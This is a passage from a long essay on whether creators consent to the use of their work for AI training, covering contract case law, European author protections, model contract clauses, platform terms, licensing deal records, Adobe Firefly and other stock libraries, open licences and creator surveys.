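Lawyers call a technology that appears after a contract is signed a "new use", and American courts have been deciding disputes about new uses since long before AI. The decisions that matter most for books come from New York, where many authors and publishers agree in their contracts to have disputes decided.

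In 1939 the composer Igor Stravinsky licensed Disney to use *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia*. The licence let Disney record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for the film. Disney released *Fantasia* on video in 1991, and Boosey & Hawkes, which by then owned Stravinsky's rights, sued. FindLaw's *Second Circuit Reversal Regarding Disney's Fantasia On Videocassettes* reports that in 1998 the federal appeals court for New York reversed a lower court and held that the words of the licence covered video. The court refused to favour either authors or licensees. It held that a licensee can rely on the words of a licence if they most reasonably cover the new use, and that anyone who wanted an exception should have negotiated for one.

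Three years later the same approach produced a win for authors. William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker had given Random House or its predecessor the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form", and then sold e-book rights in eight books to a start-up called Rosetta. In *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC*, Judge Sidney Stein, who now has the authors' and newspapers' combined suits against OpenAI, refused to stop Rosetta from selling the e-books. He noted that the contracts granted book-club, reprint and Braille editions separately, which would have been pointless if "in book form" covered every kind of book. The authors had also crossed out parts of the publisher's standard form, so they evidently didn't mean to give it everything. Some of the contracts mentioned "Xerox and other forms of copying, either now in use or hereafter developed", but Stein read this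 as covering only new kinds of photocopying. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties settled in 2002.

The publisher won the next big e-book case, *HarperCollins Publishers LLC v. Open Road Integrated Media, LLP*, because of a single contract clause. Jean George had signed the contract with Harper & Row in 1971 for her children's novel *Julie of the Wolves*. The clause let the publisher license the book for use in "storage and retrieval and information systems", and through computers or "other electronic means now known or hereafter invented". Forty years later, George believed that she owned the e-book rights. HarperCollins, the successor to Harper & Row, offered her a 25% royalty, so she went to Open Road, which offered 50%. In 2014 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled that the right to license e-books belonged to HarperCollins, although no commercial market for e-books had existed in 1971.

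The publisher won on a clause that George's own literary agency had drafted in 1967. But the same clause forbade the publisher to grant any such licence without her written consent, so neither side could release an e-book through a third party unless the other agreed. Buchwald accepted that this might leave the market with no e-book, but replied that the parties had written the contract that way.

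None of these courts considered AI training. All three disputes were about new ways to get a work to an audience, and the Guild can fairly say that training is different. If an e-book isn't "in book form", a set of model parameters certainly isn't, so an author with a contract like Styron's has a strong position. An author with a contract like George's has a weaker one, because "storage and retrieval and information systems" describes RAG fairly well, and a publisher could argue that a training set is also an information system. The Authors Guild's report on George's case, *HarperCollins Makes a Costly Stand on E-Book Royalties in Open Road Litigation*, quotes the finding that the forward-looking phrase was "sufficiently broad" to cover e-books. The Guild's later assurance that such phrases can't cover training is therefore a prediction about how judges will distinguish training from e-books.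 The prediction is plausible, but the result will depend on the rest of the sentence containing the phrase.

The cases also weaken the Guild's argument from the reserved-rights clause. George's contract reserved all rights that "may hereafter come into existence", but Buchwald gave the clause no weight. Following the *Fantasia* ruling, she called it a truism that authors keep whatever they haven't granted, which doesn't help determine what they granted.

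Judges in these cases decide who has authority, and they openly give up on finding out what anyone had in mind. The *Fantasia* court thought it seldom useful to ask what people intended about "something the parties were not thinking about". George died before she could give evidence, but what she wanted in 2011 is quite clear, since she had chosen a publisher and a royalty. The court's reading of her 1971 contract went against that choice. Similarly, the words of a contract can establish that a publisher was entitled to sign an AI training deal, but not that the author understood them to cover training or would have wanted them to.

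### When the contract is silent

Freelance journalists often wrote for newspapers with no written agreement about later uses. In *Tasini*, six freelancers sued over 21 articles from the early 1990s that *The New York Times*, *Newsday* and *Sports Illustrated* had licensed to electronic databases such as Nexis. The US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the writers (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Freelance writers win case over electronic reprint rights*, 2001).

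Unless a newspaper and a freelancer agree otherwise, the Copyright Act lets the newspaper print the freelancer's article only in the original issue, a revision of that issue, or a later issue of the same paper. In *New York Times Co., Inc., et al. v. Tasini et al*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2001) held that a database was none of these, because it gave users each article without the rest of the newspaper. She compared it to a library that cuts up its periodicals and files every article in a separate folder. Microfilm was different because it keeps each article in its place on the page.

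This decision bears on AI training more directly than the book cases do. An archive that a newspaper supplies for training looks much more like the folders than the microfilm, and a file of training text is hardly a revision of the Sunday edition. A developer could object that the Court was concerned with what users see, and that a model's users don't normally see the articles. But the newspaper still has to copy the articles and authorise the developer to copy them, and the default rule doesn't seem to allow either. A freelancer who wrote for a US paper in 1991 without signing anything probably still has the right to refuse this use.

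Few freelancers today are in that position. The Court pointed out that publishers could protect themselves by contract, and the Reporters Committee told publishers they would have to revise their agreements. *Tasini* does not help a writer who later signed an all-rights contract. Stronger default rules protect creators only until companies rewrite their standard contracts, which freelancers usually have little power to refuse.

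### European rules that a contract can't remove

German law makes it harder for authors to sign away rights to uses that are unknown when they sign the contract. Between 1966 and 2007, such grants were void. Since 2008, section 31a of the German Copyright Act has allowed them, but only in writing, and the author can revoke them. The right to revoke ends three months after the publisher sends notice of the planned new use to the author's last known address. If the author doesn't revoke, section 32c gives them a separate claim to fair payment. The author can't waive these protections in advance.

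If German law governed the agreement that Marta, the invented photographer, accepted in 2012, her grant of rights for unknown uses would probably fail. Such a grant must be in writing, which normally requires a signature, and she only ticked a box on a website. If she had signed on paper, the stock company would have had to write to her in 2023 to start the three-month opt-out period. She would still have to opt out, and the letter might go to an old address, but it would tell her about one particular use, when the company knew what that use was.

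Section 31a applies only to a new "type of use", which German lawyers take to mean one that is technically and economically distinct. They disagree about whether AI training qualifies. A publisher can argue that training is ordinary copying, or that text mining was already known when the author signed. Section 31(5) may help authors more. If a contract doesn't spell out the permitted uses, the purpose both parties had in mind determines which uses it covers. The publisher then has to show that the use served that purpose, whereas in New York the author had to write the exception into the contract. For a monograph from 1995, the purpose was presumably to sell it to libraries.

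In the rest of the European Union, the rules mostly cover money and information, and come from the same 2019 directive as the text-mining exception. Article 18 requires countries to ensure that authors who license or transfer their exclusive rights receive "appropriate and proportionate remuneration". Article 19 requires publishers to tell authors at least once a year how they have exploited the work and what they earned from it. Article 20 lets an author claim more if the agreed payment proves disproportionately low compared with later revenue, and Article 21 provides for a voluntary dispute procedure. Article 22 lets an author take back exclusive rights if nobody is exploiting the work.

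None of these articles mentions AI, but the first three could matter a lot when a publisher sells a training licence. A historian in Lyon who assigned her book for a small flat fee might learn from the annual statement that it was part of an AI deal and then claim a fairer share, but she couldn't stop the deal. Article 22, which resembles a veto, covers only neglected works, and a publisher that has just licensed a book to an AI developer can say it is exploiting the book. The articles also help little when a developer relies on the text-mining exception, because then there is no licence fee to share.

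### The Authors Guild's model clauses

Because old wording is so uncertain, the Authors Guild has drafted new clauses for authors to propose. It began with a clause against training without permission and later added others on AI translation, narration and cover art, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Issues Contract Clause Changes to Account for AI*. The current set, *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*, offers two main clauses on training, one for withholding AI rights and one for selling them.

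Under the first, the author reserves all rights to use the work "for purposes of training generative artificial intelligence technologies" and in AI outputs, unless the contract expressly grants them. The publisher may still use AI tools in its own operations, for example to improve marketing or make the book easier to find. This clause should do better in court than the general reservation in George's contract, because it expressly mentions AI training. In the *Rosetta* case, Stein wrote that a reservation affects the limits of a licence only if it expressly covers the new use. An all-rights contract needs a differently worded reservation, because the publisher becomes the owner of whatever the author doesn't exclude from the sale.

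The second clause lists each AI use as a separate subsidiary right. The author keeps any right that is crossed out and grants the rest to the publisher. An author who also wants to license the book directly to developers has to add wording that makes the publisher's right non-exclusive.

An author who wants to approve each deal can add an optional sentence that requires prior written consent and at least 15 business days' written notice of the terms. Without that sentence, the author has agreed to training in general and may never learn which company bought the book. Josh Bernoff points out in *Understanding and applying the Authors Guild recommended AI clauses in publishing contracts* that some authors would accept money from one developer but not from another.

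Another optional sentence stops the publisher from counting AI income against the advance. Publishers pay an author an advance and then keep the author's royalties until they cover the advance. Suppose an author still has $8,000 of an advance to earn back when the publisher licenses the book for AI training for $5,000, and the author's share is 80%, or $4,000. Normally the publisher would keep that $4,000 and reduce the unearned advance to $4,000. Under the Guild's wording, the publisher has to pay the author the $4,000 within thirty days of receiving it.

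The Guild suggests authors get 80–90% of the fee for training and 50% for RAG. It reasons that in a training deal the publisher acts more like an agent, while RAG resembles the permissions publishers already sell. Bernoff, who otherwise recommends the clauses enthusiastically, thinks authors should get about 80% for RAG too and worries that 50% will become a benchmark. In its December 2024 statement, the Guild proposed a different range, 75–85% for most deals, and complained that some academic presses were offering 25%.

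These clauses are a starting point for negotiation. The Guild acknowledges that most trade publishers have yet to settle on a way of handling AI rights, and Bernoff warns authors that they won't get everything they ask for. The clauses also don't apply to books already under contract unless the publisher agrees to an amendment. But they can make future contracts better evidence of what the author wants. For example, a contract in which the author left "AI training" on a list and crossed out "chat with character" shows that the author made a choice about each use.

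### Platform terms and how they change

Websites that publish their users' writing take a broad licence to it in their terms of service. Under Reddit's user agreement, for example, people who post keep their copyright but grant Reddit a free, permanent and irrevocable licence to copy their posts, adapt them and prepare derivative works from them. The licence covers "all media formats and channels now known or later developed", and Reddit can sublicense it.

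This is a stronger basis for a training licence than anything in a typical trade contract. The licence isn't limited to publishing or to "book form", and it includes the forward-looking phrase that decided the e-book case, the derivative right that Cambridge relied on, and the power to sublicense that was missing from the words Eve quoted. It gives users nothing like George's veto. Reddit reads it as covering AI training, and a later version of the agreement lists training as an example of a permitted use. By early 2024 the company had training licences worth $203 million, according to a news report cited in *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing* (2025). The agreement does not entitle the people who wrote the posts to any of that money.

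Developers may not depend on this reading. Regan Smith, the general counsel of a trade group for news publishers, observes in the same collection that some AI developers try to avoid the legal question by licensing only "access to" works. They pay for a clean and convenient supply of text and rely on fair use for the training. In such a deal, the platform wouldn't have to claim that its users had authorised training.

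Book publishers need an author's signature to change a contract, but platforms generally reserve the power to change their terms themselves and treat continued use of the site as agreement. In November 2024 the social network X introduced terms that expressly include training AI models in the licence its users grant. In July 2025 WeTransfer, which many photographers and designers use to send large files, announced new terms that mentioned machine learning. After users objected, WeTransfer removed the wording and said it did not train AI on their files.

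The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned companies about such changes in February 2024. It said a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The Commission cited its earlier cases against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, and Vitagene, a genetic testing company. Both companies had loosened their privacy policies and applied the changes to customer information they had already collected.

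The warning was guidance on the Commission's website, not a new rule, and it was aimed at companies that break earlier promises and hide the change. The company that emailed Marta in 2019 and gave her thirty days could say that it had hidden nothing, even though the new clause covered pictures she had uploaded years before. Reddit could say that its users had granted a licence for later technologies from the start, so mentioning AI training only spelled out what they had already agreed to. In March 2024 Reddit disclosed that the Commission's staff had opened a non-public inquiry into the company's licensing of users' posts for AI training.

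Reddit's argument may well be right as a matter of contract, but it is much less convincing as an account of what its users knew. Someone who answered a question about a leaking boiler on Reddit in 2014 had agreed to terms covering "later developed" media formats, but probably wasn't thinking about them. Users accepted the same terms whether they would have been pleased to help train a model or would have deleted their answers.

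## What the record of licensing deals and licensed models shows

Contracts determine what an intermediary is entitled to do with a creator's work. The record of AI deals shows what intermediaries have done so far, but it consists mostly of press releases, company accounts and news reports, none of them written to document consent. Two groups of researchers have compiled lists from this material and counted how often the money reaches the creators.

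### Two counts of public deals

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly reported deals from 2016 to 2025. They found only six that share revenue with creators, and 57 with no disclosed sum. The disclosed sums for deals without revenue sharing total $677.3 million. For deals that share revenue, the only public figure is $2,500, and they conclude that creators' royalties round to zero.

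*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) uses a shorter list of 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025, of which seven (29%) paid the original creator, compared with 8% in the longer list. Both lists draw on announcements, filings and media reports, so most of the gap comes from which deals each group included and how it classified them.

Some entries in the longer list aren't deals. Four are lawsuits, including the one *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, and another records Apple's reported talks with news publishers. Jia and colleagues mark a deal as sharing revenue when public sources mention it. Four of the six they found share revenue with creators, namely Adobe's stock contributors, ElevenLabs' voice actors, Mubert's musicians and HarperCollins' authors. In the other two, the AI companies Perplexity and ProRata share revenue with news publishers, and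 nothing in the list indicates that a reporter gets any of it.

The shorter list is a stranger mix, which includes Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica for about $8 billion, daily satellite images of the Earth, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers. Its seven paying deals include some that involve Mercor, which hires experts to produce new training material, and independent film-makers who sold unpublished footage by the minute. The experts and film-makers were always likely to get paid because their buyers wanted new or unused work. Their situation has little in common with that of someone whose old articles are in a newspaper archive.

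Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that the other 17 deals reward only intermediaries, but their own table supports this for only about half of them. They mark several others as "unclear", "partial" or not applicable. The two lists also disagree about some of the same companies:

| Intermediary | Jia and colleagues | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins | Revenue share, $2,500 a book | Creator paid, $5,000 a title split equally |
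| Shutterstock | No share reported | Partial, through a royalty fund |
| Taylor & Francis | No share reported | Unclear |
| Wiley | No share reported | Creator not paid |
| Reddit | No share reported | Creator not paid |
| Adobe Stock | Revenue share | Not listed |

The claim that royalties round to zero is weaker than it sounds because it compares $2,500, one HarperCollins author's half of the fee for one book, with $677.3 million, the total from 15 deals. Nobody knows how much HarperCollins' authors received altogether. The larger figure also includes at least $100 million that went to Shutterstock, which has a fund for its contributors, and $44 million that went to Wiley, which says it pays royalties on its AI deals. So about a fifth of the money in the "no share" column went to companies that pass some of it on, though perhaps not much.

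The counts show little public evidence that creators are paid. Even the largest news deals, such as News Corp's, have no reported share for the people who wrote the articles.

### What undisclosed terms hide

Outsiders lack other details besides the sums. Eight of the 73 entries don't even name the buyer. Announcements seldom include the length of the licence or whether the developer may keep using a trained model after the licence ends. They may also leave out payments to creators, particularly when the intermediary makes them under old contracts and sees nothing to announce.

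Jia and colleagues warn that their list probably undercounts deals and leans towards large, English-language and American ones. Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 deals, which suggests how many the list misses or was compiled too early to include. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call their own examples "incomplete but representative", but it is hard to see how they could know. A small picture agency's deal would probably not make the news, whether the agency wrote to each of its photographers before signing or told nobody.

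Most importantly for consent, neither list records whether anyone asked the creators. Payment is a poor guide to whether they agreed. Adobe is among the six companies that share revenue, yet it gives its contributors no way to refuse. Anthropic's settlement paid authors a very large sum for books that the company had copied without permission. People who write for Wikipedia, by contrast, agree to let strangers reuse their text without pay.

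Some licensing deals give creators both payment and a choice. HarperCollins asked its authors one by one, and *Le Monde*'s journalists got a 25% share through their unions. But a researcher with only the lists of licensing deals and licensed models could not tell the HarperCollins arrangement from Adobe's.

### Wiley, Taylor & Francis and Reddit

The academic publisher Wiley has been unusually open about licensing books to AI developers without asking their authors. In 2024 it told The Bookseller, a British trade magazine, that it had earned $23 million from AI deals, expected another $21 million that financial year, and offered authors "no specific opt-out". It would not name the buyers, so a Wiley author who objects to one developer but not another can't find out which one has the book.

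Wiley said that letting authors opt in or out of particular licences would support AI developers' "specious claim that licensing is not scalable". This makes sense as legal strategy, because in a fair-use case a publisher that can license thousands of books at once has better evidence of a market for training licences that could be harmed. But it is an odd thing to tell an author, since Wiley is defending the principle that developers should ask permission while not asking its own authors.

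Giving authors a choice probably doesn't make licensing unworkable, either. Cambridge University Press wrote to its authors to ask for their agreement, and Shutterstock lets contributors exclude their pictures through an account setting. Both methods have drawbacks, and Cambridge's leaves out every author who never replies. In a later interview with The Bookseller, Josh Jarrett, who runs Wiley's AI business, gave a more practical reason for relying on existing contracts, which was that they let Wiley keep up with fast-moving technology companies.

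Speed is a fair reason for not writing to every author before a first deal in 2024, but it is less convincing now that the business is permanent. Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’* reports that Wiley's AI revenue rose 23% to $49 million in the 2025–26 financial year. Wiley's results for the year to April 2026 give the same figure, about 3% of the company's revenue, and put its total AI income so far above $110 million. Some of this comes from partnerships and corporate customers, so it isn't all payment for training. Wiley could offer an opt-out without delaying any deal, as long as it removed objectors' books from the next delivery.

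Jarrett also said that Wiley pays royalties under its author contracts whenever it licenses content. But both deal lists show no payment to Wiley's authors, presumably because they include only payments that the announcements mentioned. If Jarrett is right, Wiley's authors are paid for this use of their work, though they can't refuse it.

Taylor & Francis, which owns Routledge, gave less explanation and caused more anger. In July 2024 its authors complained that they had been given no chance to opt out of a $10 million deal with Microsoft and would get no extra payment. According to The Bookseller, the company later confirmed that it expected $75 million from two AI partnerships. Boston College Law Library reports in a guide for researchers that every publisher with an announced deal has promised to pay authors according to their contracts. Both accounts can be true, because a historian who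 sold a chapter for a flat fee, or for a free copy of the book, can be treated as the contract requires and still get nothing from an AI deal.

The complaints show that some authors minded, but not how many. An academic who was pleased that a model would learn from her monograph had no reason to write to a journalist. Taylor & Francis and Wiley gave their authors no choice, so there is no record of what those authors would have chosen, the one piece of evidence that would have settled how they felt about these deals.

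Reddit's deal with Google is worth about $60 million a year and gives Google a continuing feed of posts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe it as a bargain in which people get a free service and the platform gets rights to what they write. Users never expected royalties, so going unpaid wrongs them less than it would wrong a novelist. But the bargain they knew about was that Reddit sold advertising next to their posts, and many had been posting for a decade before the company also began selling the posts themselves.

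### Adobe Firefly

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, also runs Adobe Stock, a library of photographs, illustrations and videos that contributors upload for sale. In March 2023 it launched Firefly, an image generator. Adobe (2026) says it trained the first commercial version on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed content and works whose copyright has expired. Adobe has promoted Firefly ever since as a responsible alternative to generators trained on pictures from the open web.

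Adobe is both the stock company and the developer, which were separate in Marta's case. It therefore had no licence fee to negotiate and no payment from an outside buyer that it might have had to share, and it alone decided what the contributors' pictures were worth as training material.

Adobe relies on the phrase "developing new features and services" in its contributor agreement. The June 2024 version (Adobe, 2024) lists this among several purposes for which the company has a perpetual, royalty-free licence to use each work. The same phrase appears in Adobe (2018), five years before Firefly. So unlike Marta's stock company, Adobe didn't need to add a machine-learning clause or email contributors about one.

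The plain words favour Adobe, since Firefly is certainly a new service. A contributor could reply that the surrounding purposes all concern running a stock library, such as presenting, archiving and protecting the pictures. The next sentence of the agreement, about marketing, mentions "our other products and services", which suggests that the drafters knew how to refer to the rest of Adobe's business when they wanted to. This is a respectable argument, but a court that followed the *Fantasia* decision would probably ask why the contributor hadn't negotiated an exception. (Nobody negotiates with a stock website.)

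VentureBeat interviewed several unhappy contributors in 2023. Eric Urquhart, an artist who joined the library in 2012 and has several thousand images there, said that nobody was thinking about AI back then. Dean Samed, a British digital artist with more than 2,000 images, didn't recall being notified. He accepted that Adobe might have the legal right, "because we all signed the terms of service", but thought the training was neither ethical nor fair. The contributors wished Adobe had told them in advance and offered an opt-out from the start.

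They also complained about competition. Rob Dobi has photographed abandoned buildings in the north-eastern United States for twenty years. He asked Firefly for a derelict asylum with peeling paint and a dirty floor, and got pictures similar to his own. He also said his photographs were selling less well. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe’s Promises to Creators* (2024) reported that contributors' earnings across the whole library were at a record high. Both can be true, especially since contributors include people who upload AI-generated pictures.

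Adobe told these artists that Firefly was still a test version, that the company was talking with the community and that it remained committed to paying creators. A spokesperson said that Adobe heard the artists' concerns but was also hearing "a great deal of excitement" about the tools. That was probably true, but it doesn't explain why Adobe didn't give contributors a choice, which would have let the unhappy ones leave while the excited ones stayed in.

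VentureBeat consulted three lawyers, two of whom said they weren't familiar with Adobe's contributor agreement. The third, Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex, called the terms very broad and said that people don't read them. If he is right, the licence's breadth makes it legally strong but poor evidence of what contributors had in mind.

#### The bonus

Adobe paid its fourth annual Firefly bonus on 17 September 2026. The contributor agreement promises payment only for licence sales. Adobe describes the bonus as discretionary, says its existing terms already permit the training, and declines to discuss future payments. It calculates each bonus from the contributor's pictures and videos it considered for training over the previous year, and from the number of licences those items sold in the same period. It has not published how it weights these two factors.

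Because the bonus is tied to sales, a photograph that sold forty times earns its maker more than one that never sold, even if the two are equally useful for training. And if customers start generating pictures instead of buying them, the photographer's bonus falls along with the sales.

In 2024 the formula counted photographs Adobe had approved in the previous twelve months, so a contributor who had uploaded thousands of pictures before then and none since would have received little or nothing for them that year, even if Firefly still depended on them. The 2026 wording counts items "considered for training" during the year, which may include older work. Adobe also lowered the minimum withdrawal for three months, from $25 to $1, for anyone who received a bonus, which suggests many payments were small.

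#### Leaving

Adobe states on its 2026 help page that it currently does "not offer an opt-out option" for stock content. When a contributor complained about this on Adobe's forum, in *Contributors cannot opt out of AI/ML training* (2025), an experienced user pointed out that people can opt out by deleting their pictures.

Without 90 days' written notice, a contributor may remove no more than 100 items or 10% of the portfolio, whichever is greater, in any 90-day period. Someone with 2,000 pictures, like Samed, could remove 200 straight away. Licences granted to Adobe before a removal survive it, although the agreement limits Adobe to "internal archival and reference purposes" after a contributor leaves altogether. The agreement doesn't make clear whether Adobe may train its next model on a deleted picture. In 2023, Dobi wondered whether removing old work had any point once a model had learned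 from it.

Deleting a picture also ends its sales, so refusing means losing income. This matters most to people who built up their portfolios before 2023. A photographer who joins in 2026 can read on the help page that Adobe trains on stock pictures, and she can sell elsewhere without losing any existing income. Her upload is reasonable evidence that she accepts the terms. The Firefly label covers her pictures and Urquhart's alike, although Urquhart's uploads from 2012 are not evidence of any view about AI.

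#### AI-generated pictures in the training set

In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on images from rival generators. Adobe had never made this clear while promoting Firefly as the safer product. These images made up about 5% of the training images, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*. People had made them with tools such as Midjourney and uploaded them to Adobe Stock, which accepted them like any other contribution. Adobe responded that its moderators check every upload for copyrighted material, trademarks and artists' names.

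That check can catch a picture of a famous cartoon character, but it does nothing about consent. Suppose an illustrator has refused every licence and has never used Adobe Stock. Midjourney's developers copy her drawings from the web, a hobbyist uses Midjourney to generate a picture influenced by them, and Adobe trains on that picture. Adobe has a licence from everyone it dealt with. The hobbyist also qualifies for a bonus, as Shibu reported of people who had submitted such images in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney*. The illustrator gets nothing and has no setting that would keep her work from influencing Adobe's model.

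How much this matters depends on how much of an illustrator's work survives two rounds of training, which is probably very little for most illustrators. The stronger objection concerns Adobe's marketing. The Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024) reports that Rebecca Tushnet, who teaches copyright and advertising law at Harvard, thought the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less safe for commercial users but did undermine the idea that it was different from competing services.

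The problem remains, since AI-generated content still counts towards the 2026 bonus. The contributor who complained on Adobe's forum in February 2025 calculated that AI-generated pictures made up 82% of the library's illustrations, about 162 million out of 197 million. This figure covers only the illustrations in the library, not the training set that Adobe selects from it. But it means that a developer who wants to train only on human-made pictures can no longer take everything in a licensed library.

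### Shutterstock and Getty Images

Shutterstock mainly sells to other companies. According to Jia and colleagues, Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI each agreed to pay it at least $25 million. Meta is also a customer. Shutterstock set up a fund to share some of this income with contributors. Contributors can exclude their work from future datasets through an account setting, which permits licensing by default.

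Shutterstock's policy improves on Adobe's because contributors can refuse AI training and still sell their pictures, losing only their share of the fund. But as with any opt-out, contributors who left the setting unchanged may never have seen it. The setting also applies only to datasets that Shutterstock has yet to deliver, so it came too late for anything customers had already received.

Getty Images built its generator with the chip company Nvidia and trained it only on Getty's library of licensed creative pictures. Creative Bloq reports that contributors whose work is in the training set receive recurring payments. These suit the technology better than a single fee, because Getty can keep earning money from the model after training ends. They also give contributors a firmer expectation of payment than Adobe's discretionary bonus does. Getty has sued Stability AI for copying its pictures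 without a licence, but that suit is about Getty's permission. Neither the suit nor the payments establish that the photographers agreed to the use of their work in Getty's own generator.

Individual contributors receive little whichever company pays. Freepik, another stock library, licensed about 200 million images for roughly $6 million, or between two and four cents each, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. If Freepik passed on half, a contributor with 1,000 pictures would get between $10 and $20. Many people wouldn't spend an evening reading the terms for that amount, so their staying in is weak evidence of how they feel.

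The clearest consent in the image business comes from a deal that covered only new work. When Adobe began working on a video generator, it offered artists about $3 a minute for footage made to train it, according to Creative Bloq. An artist who filmed ten minutes of people walking would have earned about $30, which is low pay for a permanent licence. But she knew what the footage was for before she made it, and she could refuse and lose only the fee.

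### What a label certifies

"Ethically sourced" has no fixed legal meaning when a company applies it to an AI model. A customer might take it to mean that the developer didn't scrape the web, that it holds licences, that creators got paid, or that they agreed. Tushnet thought Adobe needn't disclose its training data as long as it doesn't mislead consumers.

Adobe promises on its website that it trains only on content for which it has "rights or permission", and adds that training on pictures collected from the web without permission isn't fair to creators. The "or" matters because a company can have the right to use Urquhart's pictures under an old agreement without having his permission in any sense he would recognise. Adobe has good evidence that it holds licences and pays contributors something, but none that the people who joined before 2023 agreed to AI training.

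The promise also applies only to particular models, not to everything sold under the Firefly name. By November 2026, Firefly customers could also use "top industry AI models" from other companies (Adobe, 2026). Adobe's statements about its own training data don't cover those models. An advertising agency that chose Firefly because of how its training data was sourced now has to check which model its designers select.

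Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the composer and former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex launched in January 2024, offers independent certification to developers that don't rely on fair use. Under its launch criteria, training data must be in the public domain, belong to the developer, carry a suitable open licence, or be provided to the developer expressly for training under a contract with a party that has the rights to make that contract.

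Fairly Trained asks for the rights holder's agreement, not the creator's. Marta's picture would qualify even if nobody had told her, provided that her stock company had the power to sublicense it for AI training. The company supplied its library to the developer under a signed contract for that purpose.

The criteria may be harder for a company in Adobe's position to meet. Adobe got its pictures directly from contributors, who before 2023 provided them for sale, so it is difficult to describe those uploads as made expressly for training. A developer that bought the same pictures from a separate stock company, under equally vague contributor terms, would have an easier case because the intermediary makes the paperwork look better, even though the creators would know just as little.

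The certificate serves its purpose, which is to separate developers that pay for licences from those that copy works without one and then claim fair use. It would also certify creators' consent if it required the intermediary to show that its contributors had agreed to AI training. A large stock library with contracts from 2012 would then find it much harder to supply a certified model.

### Openly licensed text

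Some developers avoid intermediaries by training on works that anyone may reuse. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two language models on it. The material includes old books, government documents, scientific papers, software and Wikipedia pages.

An open licence gives the public permission to use a work without asking. The most familiar ones come from Creative Commons, which published its first set in 2002. Its basic attribution licence lets anyone copy and adapt a work for any purpose, including a commercial one, if they credit the creator, and the creator can't revoke it for people who keep to the terms. A blogger who chooses this licence permits much more than Marta did when she allowed one company to find paying customers for her picture.

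The blogger's choice is therefore better evidence of willingness than a stock contract, even if he made it in 2009 without having heard of language models. But like a biobank donor's broad consent, it has limits. People who picked the attribution licence wanted credit, and a chatbot trained on ten million pages doesn't normally name those people. In 2019 IBM released nearly a million openly licensed photographs from Flickr for face recognition research, and some of the photographers were dismayed to find their pictures included.

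Not everyone chose an open licence freely, either. Wikipedia accepts text only under one, and many research funders require one for the papers they pay for. A biologist whose paper is in the Common Pile may have accepted the licence as a routine requirement, so it is evidence mainly of what her funder wanted. She has less to complain about than Urquhart, because nobody deceived her and the rule's stated purpose was to let strangers reuse the work.

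Creative Commons holds that the conditions in its licences apply only where copyright law requires permission. A developer that thinks training is fair use can therefore ignore the attribution condition, but then it isn't relying on the licence and can't cite it as the creator's consent.

"Open" can also mean only that anyone can download the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas class LAION and Common Crawl as open commons, which they describe as relying on public funding, research mandates or voluntary contribution. Common Crawl is a vast copy of the public web, and LAION's best-known collections consist of links to pictures found there, with their captions. The only volunteers were the people who gave their time to assemble these collections, not the people who made the pictures.

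Even a genuine open licence may not come from the creator. Anyone who uploads a dataset can attach a licence to it, including someone who copied the contents from elsewhere. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information and over half of the stated licences were wrong. A developer who relies on stated open licences will end up with some works whose makers had reserved all rights.

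## What creators say they want: surveys and interviews

Adobe's and Wiley's contributors couldn't refuse, so the deals don't show what they wanted. Since 2023, universities, authors' groups, collecting societies and a few companies have asked creators what they want, and the results seem contradictory. In one survey, 84% of visual artists said they would sign up to a scheme that pays them when AI developers use their work, but in another, 90% of photographers said they had no interest in licensing pictures for machine learning.

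These answers are stated preferences, which are what people say they want or would accept rather than what they choose when they get a real offer. Much of the contradiction comes from differences in the questions asked. Almost all creators agree that developers should have to ask their permission, but they disagree widely about how they would answer.

### Should developers have to ask?

The Australian Society of Authors received 928 responses to its annual survey, open to non-members for the first time, and 98% thought AI companies should ask permission before training on authors' and illustrators' work. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), a British collecting society for writers, emailed its members in the summer of 2024, advertised its survey on social media and received 13,574 responses. It asked, "do you feel you should be asked for your permission?" ALCS's *A Brave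 New World?* reports that 91% said yes and 3% said no. DACS, the equivalent society for British visual artists, received about 1,000 responses in early 2024, and its *New survey shows 89% of UK artists want the Government to better protect their work* puts the figure in favour of being asked at 95%.

The Authors Guild surveyed more than 2,400 American authors in late 2023, and about 96% said that developers should need writers' consent and should pay them. The Guild called this very likely the highest level of agreement in its 111-year history. The question combined consent and payment, so authors who cared about only one of these would probably also have said yes.

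Support drops a little when the question is about opt-in. About 600 of the 3,000 members of the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, answered a survey published in January 2026. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 85% wanted opt-in as the default. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a Cambridge study of 258 novelists and 74 people who work in publishing, and The Independent reports that it found 86% in favour of opt-in. The drop makes sense, since someone can want a say and still think a well-publicised opt-out provides one.

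Creators who like AI also want developers to ask for consent. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) describes 41% of the creative workers in its survey as a "pragmatic middle", most of whom use AI every week. In this group, 86% said AI had been good for their work overall, and 92% said developers shouldn't train on artists' work without consent.

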